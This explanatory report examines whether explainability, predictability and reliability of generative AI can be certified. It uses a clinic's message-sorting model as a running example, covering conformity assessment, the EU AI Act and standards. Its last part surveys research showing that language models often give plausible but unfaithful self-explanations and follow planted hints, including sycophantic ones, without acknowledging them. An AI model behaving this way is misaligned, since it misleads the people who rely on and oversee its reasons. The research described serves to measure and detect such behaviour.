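# Whether explainability, predictability and reliability can be certified for generative AI

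## What certifying a property of an AI system involves

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a named product, service, organisation or person's skill meets requirements set beforehand. Lifts, pacemakers and children's car seats undergo assessments of this general kind before they are sold. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code after training on large amounts of existing material. Its buyers would like similar assurance about three properties in particular, which are why a system gave the output it did (explainability), what it will do next and especially when it will go wrong (predictability), and whether it will keep doing its job (reliability).

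A clinic might receive several hundred messages a day through its website, about anything from repeat prescriptions to rashes to chest tightness that began the night before. A language model sorts the messages into three piles (today, this week and routine) and gives a sentence of reasons for each decision. A nurse then works through the piles. If the model puts the message about chest tightness in the wrong pile, nobody will open it until later in the week. The clinic would like the system to be certified before it starts using it, and the company selling the system would like a certificate to show customers.

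### Who issues the statement, and who checks them

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020), from the two organisations that head worldwide technical standardisation, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. The type of assessment depends on who carries it out. When the company that sells the message sorter tests it, the assessment is first-party and the resulting statement is a declaration. This is still true if the company hires outside consultants and controls their work, so an external audit announced by a developer may still be first-party. When the clinic runs its own tests before buying, the assessment is second-party. The standard also counts assessments by consumer groups and some regulators as second-party, because they represent users. A third party is independent of the seller and has no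 interest as a user, and only a third party's statement counts as certification. Certification therefore requires an independent evaluation first, as NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, points out.

The assessors first select samples or documents, then test, inspect or audit them. Someone then reviews the results, decides whether they demonstrate conformity and, if they do, issues the statement. Surveillance follows, in which parts of the assessment are repeated to keep the statement valid. The issuer can suspend or withdraw the statement, which conveys assurance but is not by itself a legal guarantee.

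Verification confirms that a claim about the past is true, for instance that the sorter made a given number of errors on last year's messages. The clinic is mostly interested in how the sorter will perform in the future, but validation, as ISO/IEC defines it, confirms only that a claim about an intended future use is plausible.

A certifier can be believed because an accreditation body has examined its competence and impartiality. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from two European standards organisations, describes this system in five levels. The first is the rules for the product or organisation under assessment. The next three are rules for assessors in a particular field, general rules for each kind of assessment, and requirements on the assessors' competence, which accreditation tests. The fifth is a standard for the accreditation bodies themselves.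 Agreements among these bodies let a certificate from one country count in another, which requires that a laboratory in the second country would have reached the same result.

### A certificate for the company or for the product

Certifiers can examine different things, and a buyer who sees only the logo may not notice which one was certified. A management-system certificate covers how a company is run, including whether it has people responsible for risk, keeps records, handles complaints and reviews its own procedures. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management-system standard for AI. A product certificate covers the product itself, in this case the sorter. A process certificate covers a way of doing something, such as the company's routine for retesting the sorter after each change.

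For AI, the management-system certificate is the easiest kind to set up and arguably the most useful. Kuch and Kirmes, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, argue in *AI Certification* that the standards for running a certification are largely in place and can cope with complex systems. They say deep neural networks still lack the technical content, meaning agreed quantities to measure, thresholds, and reproducible test methods. Until science supplies these, they argue, an assessor has to approach such a system indirectly, through the company's management system. A well-managed company monitors the conditions in which its model runs and controls some of its inputs and outputs, so its management system can limit the damage from behaviour that nobody can fully foresee. They call certificates of this kind "the only trust anchor available" for such systems.

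Under the EU's former medical device directives, European assessors expected makers of ordinary medical software to submit their whole quality system to audit, because nobody can test software exhaustively. The current rules no longer require this, but CEN and CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that has chosen to have only its product checked.

So there is good precedent for certifying the maker when the product is hard to test. But a company can follow all its procedures, and have an accurate management-system certificate, and still ship the clinic a sorter that misses chest pain.

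### What has to exist before a property can go on a certificate

The European standard for bicycle helmets, EN 1078, is an example of a complete set of requirements. A laboratory straps the helmet to a metal dummy head, drops both onto an anvil and records the shock inside the head.

| What the certifier needs | For a bicycle helmet |
|---|---|
| A defined object | One helmet model in stated sizes, with samples for the laboratory |
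| A definition of the property | Shock absorption: how well the helmet reduces the blow that reaches the head |
| A measure | Peak acceleration inside the dummy head, in multiples of gravity (g) |
| A threshold | No more than 250 g |
| A test that independent laboratories can repeat with similar results | A drop onto a flat anvil at about 5.4 metres per second, and another onto a kerb-shaped anvil at about 4.6 |
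| Stated operating conditions | Samples at 50 °C, at −20 °C and after artificial ageing |
| A period of validity | At most five years for the EU certificate |

A helmet's certificate does not guarantee that the cyclist will survive a collision with a lorry. The certified property has to be narrower than the safety the cyclist cares about, because two laboratories can agree about acceleration in a dummy head but could never agree about safety in general. A committee also had to choose the threshold, because no fact of nature sets it.

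Even a developer's thorough tests do not necessarily fill these rows, because developers build tests to improve one system. A certifier needs a method that gives comparable results across many makers' systems. This is why Kuch and Kirmes want standards bodies to agree on the methods, and suggest that laboratories may need common reference datasets.

A certifier can issue a certificate even if some of the rows are nearly empty. ISO/IEC vocabulary defines a specified requirement as a stated need or expectation, which may be detailed or general. "The provider shall take appropriate steps to make outputs understandable" therefore qualifies. An auditor can certify against that requirement, but two competent auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

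### What is awkward about a language model

A large language model is a network that can have billions or trillions of numerical settings, called weights. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Suppose that for a message about a mild sore throat the model gives "routine" a probability of 0.7 and "this week" a probability of 0.3. If a nurse enters the same message ten times, the system will label it "routine" about seven times and "this week" about three times.

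An operator can remove most of this randomness by always choosing the most likely token. This makes the answer to a given message more consistent, but no more likely to be correct. The answer may also change when another patient describes the same throat symptoms in different words.

The deeper difficulty is that a language model has no full specification to test against, as payroll software does. Developers train the model by adjusting its weights until it predicts existing text well, and then adjusting them further so that its answers score well with human or automated judges. Developers also write guidelines for how their models should behave, and some use them in training, but no document gives the correct output for each input. Under the definitions in ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the international standard on AI terms usually cited by its number, 22989, AI that encodes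 information implicitly, from experience or raw data, produces outputs "with a given probability of error."

If the helmet passes a drop test at 5.4 metres per second, it will also pass at 4, so a few drops cover thousands of gentler ones. Test results for a language model don't extend to untested inputs in this way. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that small changes to the input of a modern machine-learning model can change the output chaotically, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee its behaviour. The sorter may handle "tight chest since last night" correctly but get "chest feels funny, probably nothing" wrong. Freezing the model doesn't solve this problem. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) explains that a system that has stopped learning still gives unpredictable results for inputs that its training data barely covered,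 and a fair share of the messages any clinic receives are oddly phrased.

Other rows of the table are also hard to specify. The object is hard to define because a whole system sorts the messages: the model, its written instructions, its sampling settings, any filters, the web form and the nurse. If one line of the instructions changes, the system is no longer the one the laboratory tested. The operating conditions are whatever patients choose to type. And if the company that runs the model replaces it in March, a certificate from January describes a product that the clinic no longer uses.

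Repeatable testing is still possible. Once someone has defined what counts as an error, two laboratories that draw large enough samples from the same stock of messages can compare error rates, even if individual answers differ.

### Explainability, predictability and reliability

ISO/IEC 22989 treats explainability, predictability and reliability as aspects of trustworthiness. It defines explainability as a system's ability to express the "important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way that humans can understand. ITI (2022), a trade association of technology companies, adopts this definition in its guidance. The explanation need not show that the decision was the best one. Under the standard, a system is predictable if the people concerned can make reliable assumptions about its output, and reliable if it consistently behaves as intended and gives the intended results.

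These definitions predate the boom in language models, and the revision under way does not change them. The draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), adds entries for large language models, tokens and prompts but adds nothing to the terms on trustworthiness. Voting on it closed in November 2025. ISO and IEC also registered a second amendment in October 2025.

NIST, the US standards institute, groups these properties differently in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which lists reliability and explainability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI but has no separate entry for predictability. The framework uses "explainability" to mean a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, which requires more than a list of important factors. For reliability, NIST borrows a definition from another ISO/IEC document, which *Update Opacity*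 (2026) also quotes: the ability to perform as required, "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions." This wording is the more useful one for a certifier because it allows for operating conditions and a period of validity, though whoever writes the requirement must still define "failure."

A text from the Bureau of Indian Standards describes reliability assessment as an estimate of failure-free operation, and adds that it does not determine whether an output is factually correct or safe. Under that description, a message sorter that never crashes but files heart attacks under "routine" could score very well. For the clinic, the requirement has to state that a badly misplaced message counts as a failure. A common method is some way off, as ISO and IEC's planned specification for measuring reliability statistically, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence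 — Reliability assessment of AI systems*, was still a working draft in May 2026.

Under a newer specification, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), explainability depends on whether "a given human audience" can comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Those reasons can be rationales, which identify what actually affected the decision, or justifications, which give enough information to support the decision whether or not that information played any part in it. If the model moves the chest message to "today" and writes that chest tightness can signal a heart problem, that is a sound justification, even though the patient's capital letters may have been what tipped the decision. The specification counts either kind of reason as an explanation once someone has put it in terms people understand.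 It also accepts that an explanation for end users may favour comprehension over faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the output. The nurse therefore can't tell from a certificate that says only "explainable" which kind of reason she is reading.

It is also unclear how to measure explainability. An early draft taxonomy by NIST (2021) put it among the qualities that depend on human judgement rather than an automated process, so a test would need human participants, and people with different training will understand different things. Under the guidance that accompanies NIST's Risk Management Framework, organisations should properly document which characteristics they cannot measure, but that documentation gives a certifier nothing to compare with a threshold.

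*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate indicators such as performance and safety, at scales ranging from a single user's query to the direction of the whole field. Only the smaller scales are useful to a certifier. Even there, someone must decide whose expectations count, because the engineer who built a system and a nurse in her first week will expect different things of it.

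An AI system can have one of the three properties without the others. For example, a neural network that reads postcodes on envelopes might consistently misread one in a thousand, the rate its contract allows. It is reliable by that contract, but nobody can predict which envelope it will misread or explain why it misread one. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports that practitioners call a worse version of this the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but no one knows which are wrong.

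*Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) notes that a system's failures can be predictable. If a hospital buys a dictation program for a ward where it garbles every recording made beside a running ventilator, the program is predictable, because staff know when it will fail even if they don't understand why. But it is not reliable for use on that ward.

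A system can be explainable without being predictable or reliable. An example is a greenhouse alarm that follows one printed rule, to sound when the sensor reads below two degrees, but has a loose wire in the sensor. Every false alarm has a complete and truthful explanation, but nobody can predict the next one, and the explanations do not make the tomatoes any safer.

The clinic therefore needs three separate claims. A reliability claim might be that over six months, for messages in English from adult patients, the sorter places no more than one in 500 urgent messages below "today," where a panel of doctors decides what is urgent. The numbers are invented, but a laboratory could test a claim this specific. A predictability claim would have to concern people as well as software, for instance how often an experienced nurse can predict which messages the sorter will misplace. An explainability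 claim could be that the sentence of reasons names the words in the message that determined its pile. To check that, a laboratory needs a way to find out what determined the pile without relying on the model's own explanation.

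## What the EU AI Act asks for and how conformity is shown

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, contains the most developed legal requirements for anything like explainability, predictability or reliability in AI. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that when the EU adopted the Act in 2024, regulators around the world were mostly issuing ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. Most of the relevant duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a few fall on the deployer, which uses the system. For the message sorter, the provider is the company selling it and the deployer is the clinic.

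The demands apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is by having a use listed in Annex III to the Act, which covers sensitive uses in eight areas. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and credit scoring. The second is by being a product, or a safety component of one, for which EU rules require a third-party assessment, as they do for lifts and many medical devices. The sorter may well qualify both ways, since EU medical device law requires third-party assessment of most software that informs treatment decisions, and Annex III includes triage of emergency patients. It is debatable, though, whether a clinic's web form counts as emergency care.

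These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026, moved the start for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start for regulated products to 2 August 2028. Its preamble cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and one unit sold by then exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030. If the sorter counts only as a medical device and its maker sells the first copy in July 2028, a private clinic could buy the same version in 2031 without anyone having assessed it under the AI Act, although the sorter would still have to satisfy medical device law.

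### What the four articles require

None of the amendment's 43 changes to the Act touches Articles 13, 14, 15 or 86, so their 2024 wording stands.

Article 13 comes closest to requiring explainability. The provider must make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that state its purpose, its expected accuracy, and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people. The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose system can't provide such information could argue that the clause doesn't apply.

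A justification in ISO/IEC's sense, a sound reason that may have played no part in the decision, is arguably enough for Article 13. The nurse can interpret an output justified this way and act on it, and the wording does not require a rationale. The article also sets no test of interpretation, such as the share of nurses who must read an output correctly.

Article 86 lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that relied on a high-risk system for a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A clinic might reply that the sorter put the message in the routine pile, that nurses read this pile last, and that nobody opened the message until Thursday.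 This clearly explains the system's role but not why the sorter chose "routine", and it is an open question whether the clinic must explain that too. In setting out why the EU needs the Act, the Commission's own overview states that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. In such cases, the clinic could not give the patient a reason for the sorter's choice.

The right also covers only the uses in Annex III, so patients have no claim under Article 86 if the sorter is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone it. But the amendment did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it seems doubtful that anyone could use the right before December 2027.

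Under Article 14, the provider must build the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. If a system sorts patient messages into urgent and routine, a nurse can override any label she reads, but that doesn't help with urgent messages labelled routine that she hasn't read yet. She would catch some of these by checking a sample of the routine messages every hour, but the Act does not set the size of the sample or the share of errors she should catch. Article 14 sets a number only for biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

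Article 15 comes closest to requiring reliability. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, which gives buyers stated figures to hold the provider to.

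The choice of metric matters, however. If 1,000 patient messages arrive and 20 are urgent, a program that never marks anything as urgent is right about the other 980. Its accuracy is 98%, but it finds none of the patients who need help today. Any competent assessor would object to measuring a triage system by that figure, but could not point to a clause that names the right measure or states how many of the 20 the system must find. Article 15 only obliges the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and sets no deadline.

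Article 9, on risk management, goes further by requiring providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act leaves providers to define these themselves before testing.

The AI Act has no separate article on predictability. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. Some of the duties above are relevant to predictability, since the instructions must state what accuracy to expect and what might affect it, and overseers must be able to detect unexpected performance. But detecting a failure is different from foreseeing it, and no article requires the provider to test whether a nurse can tell in advance which messages the sorter will misplace.

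### Who assesses which system

The provider of a high-risk system can show conformity by internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Because this is a first-party assessment, it does not produce a certificate.

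The alternative involves a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out third-party assessments under EU law. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, can demand further evidence or tests, and issues a certificate if the system conforms. The provider's choice between the two procedures depends on the system's purpose.

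| High-risk use | Who assesses it before sale | Start of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | A notified body, or the provider alone if it fully applies harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

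The Act requires no independent assessment before sale for seven of the eight areas in Annex III. An employer that buys a high-risk CV sorter gets the provider's own statement that the sorter's accuracy is appropriate. A certifier could still offer a voluntary certificate.

The exception for biometrics depends on standards that don't exist yet. A provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications issued by the Commission, to the Act's requirements. Otherwise, it must go to a notified body. The amendment sets a similar condition for regulated products. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can now use that option only if standards or specifications also cover all of the Act's requirements for the system. More systems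 therefore need third-party assessment while standards are missing, which is a little perverse because the third party then has less to assess them against.

If the sorter is high-risk in both ways, it follows the medical device procedure under the amended Act, and the notified body would check it against the AI requirements along with the medical ones. Bodies already notified for medical devices can do this for now, provided that their independence and competence were assessed as part of that notification, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Each designation will state which technologies the body may assess. The amendment provides one code for generative AI and another for emerging technologies, including agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), so a body that may assess image classifiers won't automatically be allowed to assess a language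 model.

The sorter could even face fewer requirements. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. It can then limit the matching AI Act duties, including those in Articles 13 to 15, for the products concerned.

### Duties on the model and duties on the system

The company that sells the sorter probably did not train the language model inside it. The Act deals separately with general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. The model's provider must document it and give those companies enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it produce unwanted output), and reduce the risks it finds.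 These duties have applied since August 2025.

No notified body assesses a general-purpose model. The Act also doesn't require the model to reach any level of accuracy, because it has no single intended purpose against which to judge accuracy. The Act's one precise technical threshold for these models is 10^25 arithmetic operations used in training, above which it presumes systemic risk. That threshold measures the amount of computing used to train the model, not how often the model will misfile a message.

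So a developer's compliance with the model rules does not replace an assessment of the sorter. The sorter's maker has to meet Articles 13 to 15 itself, even though it can't fully inspect the model. The Act therefore requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs, and the amendment adds fines for breaching this duty. A developer that releases its general-purpose model for free under an open-source licence still has to make such an agreement.

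If the same company builds both the model and the high-risk system, and the system needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is now in charge of that assessment. The Commission appoints a notified body to carry it out on its behalf. This arrangement doesn't cover AI in regulated products unless the AI is part of a very large online platform or search engine, so in practice the arrangement should mostly apply to biometrics.

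### Harmonised standards

The vagueness of "appropriate" and "sufficiently" is partly deliberate. EU product law usually sets the goal and leaves the technical details to standards. The Commission asks a European standards organisation to write them, and a committee of national delegates produces a draft. An annex, normally called Annex ZA, maps each clause to the legal provision it supports. Consultants appointed by the Commission check this mapping, and the national standards bodies vote on the draft. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it then reviews the finished standard and, if the review is positive, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

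After that publication, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements the standard covers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes this as a shift in the burden of evidence. The provider must still comply with the law, but it can refer to a shared method instead of defending its own line by line. Assessors can also compare one provider's evidence with another's. A standard for Article 15 could supply the measure and the repeatable test that a certifier of reliability needs.

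In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the AI standards by April 2025. The European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that they missed this deadline and a second one in August 2025. In autumn 2025 their technical board took two decisions to support the drafting committee, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

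The first standard, EN 18286:2026, sets requirements for the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

The standard changes little for explainability, predictability and reliability. CEN-CENELEC presents it as support for Article 17 in particular, which requires providers to have a quality management system, whereas Articles 13 to 15 concern the AI system itself. The October 2025 draft of the standard, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, has clauses on quality policy, staff competence, suppliers, changes to systems and incident reports, and covers verification and validation in about one page. It defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements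 for providers. Because the draft was written for providers of any size in any sector, it is too general to set an acceptable error rate for a specific task, such as how often chest pain may be misfiled. It concerns how a company works, as does ISO/IEC 42001, with which an annex compares it.

According to the European Parliament, all the other standards for high-risk systems, including those on robustness, transparency and human oversight, were still in development in October 2026. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points developers of these models to a code of practice, which it considers a comparable tool, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

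### Why AI resists standardisation

A standard needs a method that independent laboratories can apply with consistent results. Bisconti and Galisai give several reasons why this is hard for AI, and they think the delays have technical as well as bureaucratic causes. A laboratory can suppress the random variation in a model's outputs by fixing the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws) and the hardware and software versions. But it is then no longer testing the model under the changing loads and frequent updates that the product will run with.

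Providers often don't control all the data behind a model, so a standard that required them to would block legitimate products. Models can often score well on benchmarks by matching surface patterns, and their performance can fall sharply after a small change in the data. Harmful behaviour in language models can emerge from a combination of prompts and tools that no single score captures, so an assessor needs families of tests. Those tests are hard to define tightly enough for two laboratories to agree while leaving room for new kinds of attack. A model may also change after the test, and repeating the full evaluation each time can be too expensive.

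Bisconti and Galisai write that, for many AI systems, nobody can explain the mechanism in a way that engineers would accept as proof of safety. Assessors have to rely on tests, statistics and an assurance case, which is a structured argument that links each claim about the system to its evidence and states the remaining risk.

Their most useful proposal is to define reproducibility as "stability of measured properties under controlled variation", so that two laboratories no longer need identical outputs. A laboratory would first measure the sorter with seeds and versions fixed. It would then vary the conditions in ways that resemble real use, such as different hardware, typing errors and reworded symptoms, and report how much the result changed. Individual messages might change piles between runs, but the measurement would count as reproducible if the share of urgent messages in the wrong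 pile stayed within the spread the standard allowed. To use invented numbers, a range of 1.8% to 2.3% would pass if the standard allowed a spread of one percentage point. Providers would also have to supply a test environment that outsiders can run.

This seems right, but it has limits. A system that sorts patients' messages can be perfectly reproducible and still misplace a steady 10% of the urgent ones. The stability also holds only for the kinds of variation the laboratory tested, which may not include the messages patients send later.

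Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard can't set the acceptable error rate, because a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the families of tests, and a profile for each sector to add the thresholds. A clinical profile might set a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent cases the system catches) and a minimum specificity (the share of non-urgent cases it correctly identifies as non-urgent) for a stated range of how common urgent cases are. It might also require the system's stated confidence to match its actual success rate across demographic groups.

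The sorter needs this sort of document. The 2026 amendment may help produce one, since it obliges the Commission to request standards that serve both the AI Act and product laws. But it doesn't specify thresholds, and the joint standards are supposed to build on general ones that are mostly unfinished.

### Who writes the standards

If standards decide what "appropriate" means, who drafts them matters even to people who will never read them. In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI standards process faces probe*, 2025). According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the group complained that CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, do not have to publish the drafters' names or the minutes of their meetings.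 The group also accused the Commission of failing to ensure a balanced mix of interests among the drafters.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September. In a letter of April 2026, Anjinho (2026) called for a meeting on whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness from private organisations. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but she cannot compel it to act. The committee is still drafting the standards on accuracy and robustness, and outsiders have no right to a list of the companies whose employees take part.

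## Whether a model's explanations of itself can be tested

The sorter's explanation of a label does not necessarily describe what led to the label. For example, the sorter might file a message under "routine" and write that the patient describes a mild sore throat without fever. A nurse will probably find that explanation convincing, even if the sorter chose the label because the patient ended the message with "no rush".

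A self-explanation is a model's account of why it gave an answer. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Others justify an answer after giving it. Either kind can be plausible, meaning that readers find it convincing, without being faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a paper on language models that support clinical decisions, credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg. It argues for testing faithfulness separately from accuracy, because a model can reach the right answer and give the wrong reason for it.

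A laboratory could easily measure plausibility by showing the sentences to fifty nurses and asking how convincing they are, but this would measure how well the model writes. A model that writes well can give convincing reasons for putting chest pain in the wrong pile, which makes the nurse less likely to notice the mistake. Only faithfulness could support a certificate meant to show her why the sorter made its decision.

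There is some evidence that an explanation can match human judgement without being faithful. *ICE* (2026) examined an older type of explanation, in which software scores each input word by its influence on the output. For three models judging pairs of sentences, it found no correlation (below 0.04, where 1 would be perfect) between how well the scores matched human judgement and how faithful they were. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that tested the scores by deleting words, the scores were misleading about which words mattered. Because the paper studied word scores, its results apply only loosely to explanations that models write about themselves.

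### Planting a hint

Testing faithfulness is hard because nobody has a list of the sorter's true reasons to compare with the ones it writes. One way around this is to plant a reason and check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

Suppose a laboratory runs a patient's message through the sorter, which labels it "today". The laboratory then adds a line at the top, "Reception thinks this one is routine", and runs it again with the same settings. If the label changes to "routine", the added line caused the change, because nothing else changed. The laboratory then reads the sentence of reasons and counts it as faithful if it mentions reception's opinion, or unfaithful if it mentions only mild symptoms. The score is the share of changed labels whose explanations mention the added line.

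Turpin and colleagues brought this method to wide attention in 2023. According to *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), they found that models rarely mentioned such planted features in their reasoning, even when the features had changed the answer. Later results vary widely. Chen and colleagues reported that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints only 39% of the time. Young tested a different version of the model with different prompts, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but two methods of counting acknowledgements in the same text gave 94.8% and 74.8%.

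Young used 498 multiple-choice questions and five kinds of hint, each of which pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints were a professor's supposed opinion, for example, and others were planted in the question's metadata. Twelve open-weight models (models anyone can download) changed their answers to match the hint 10,276 times. Young then had three automatic judges decide whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in each case:

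| Judge | What it did | Reasoning counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | Looked for 38 patterns such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Phrase search plus panel | Sent cases without a match to three language models, which voted | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Decided whether the hint was a reason for the answer or just a passing mention | 69.7% |

The choice of judge also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the panel, with 98.9%, and seventh under Claude, with 68.3%. Setting a lower threshold for the stricter judge would not correct for this. A buyer choosing between two products on this score might choose differently depending on which judge the laboratory had used.

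The disagreement was worst for "sycophancy" hints, which tempt a model to defer to someone's opinion. The panel counted 97.3% of these cases as faithful and Claude counted 53.9%, and the two gave the same verdict 56.5% of the time. That is hardly better than chance. Two judges who handed out verdicts at those rates without reading anything would agree on about 53.7% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

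κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The best figure for any kind of hint was 0.42.

The judges seem to have disagreed because they applied different definitions, not through carelessness. In 883 of the 885 sycophancy cases on which they disagreed, the panel had accepted the reasoning and Claude had rejected it. A model might write "the professor suggests B, but let me work through it" and then argue its way to B, which mentions the hint without saying that the model relied on it. Whoever writes the requirement has to decide whether a mention is enough. Nobody knows which judge was most accurate, because *Lie to Me* (2026), the study from which Young's data come, had no large set of hand-labelled cases to check them against. Labelling thousands of cases by hand would have cost too much.

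A standards committee could probably fix this part of the problem by defining acknowledgement precisely, publishing a few hundred cases labelled by people, and requiring any automatic judge to match those labels.

A harder problem to fix is that a hint test covers only the influences a tester has thought to plant. The sorter could mention reception's opinion every time and never mention that it treats badly spelled messages as less urgent. Failing the test is therefore good evidence that some explanations are unfaithful, but passing it is little evidence that the model discloses influences the tester didn't plant.

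*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* deletes a piece of text already in the input and checks whether the answer changes. If the sorter's explanation cites a tight chest, but the message stays in "today" after someone deletes that symptom, the explanation looks doubtful. But the patient may also have mentioned pain down one arm. Either symptom might be enough by itself, in which case deleting one changes nothing even though the sorter used both. The paper does not claim to identify the mechanism inside the model.

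Published measures of faithfulness can also disagree with each other. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) ranked the same self-explanations using two such measures to pick examples for prompts. The measures differed substantially, enough to change which explanations were picked as the most faithful.

### Predicting the answers to altered questions

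A newer kind of test doesn't rely on tricking the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that hint tests are becoming less informative, because stronger models follow hints less often and so leave fewer cases to examine. It points out that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Hint tests still produce many cases with some models. Young's design allowed for just under 30,000 hinted runs, and the models followed the hint in about a third of them. But those were open-weight models, and the trend Mayne and colleagues describe concerns the strongest models.

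Their alternative is based on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. If a model labels a patient as likely to have heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive, someone who reads the explanation should be better able to predict how the model will label a younger patient.

In the test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. The researchers then choose a second question that differs slightly from the first. Another language model, the predictor, receives the first question and answer and guesses how the model under test will answer the second question. It guesses once without reading the explanation and once after reading it. Finally, the model under test answers the second question and the researchers count the correct guesses.

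If the predictor does better with the explanation, the explanation contained useful information. The size of the raw improvement is hard to compare across models, however, because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the improvement by the most it could have been. They call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

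NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% of the time with it, the NSG is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or about 0.33, which means the explanation removed a third of the errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative number means the predictor did better without it.

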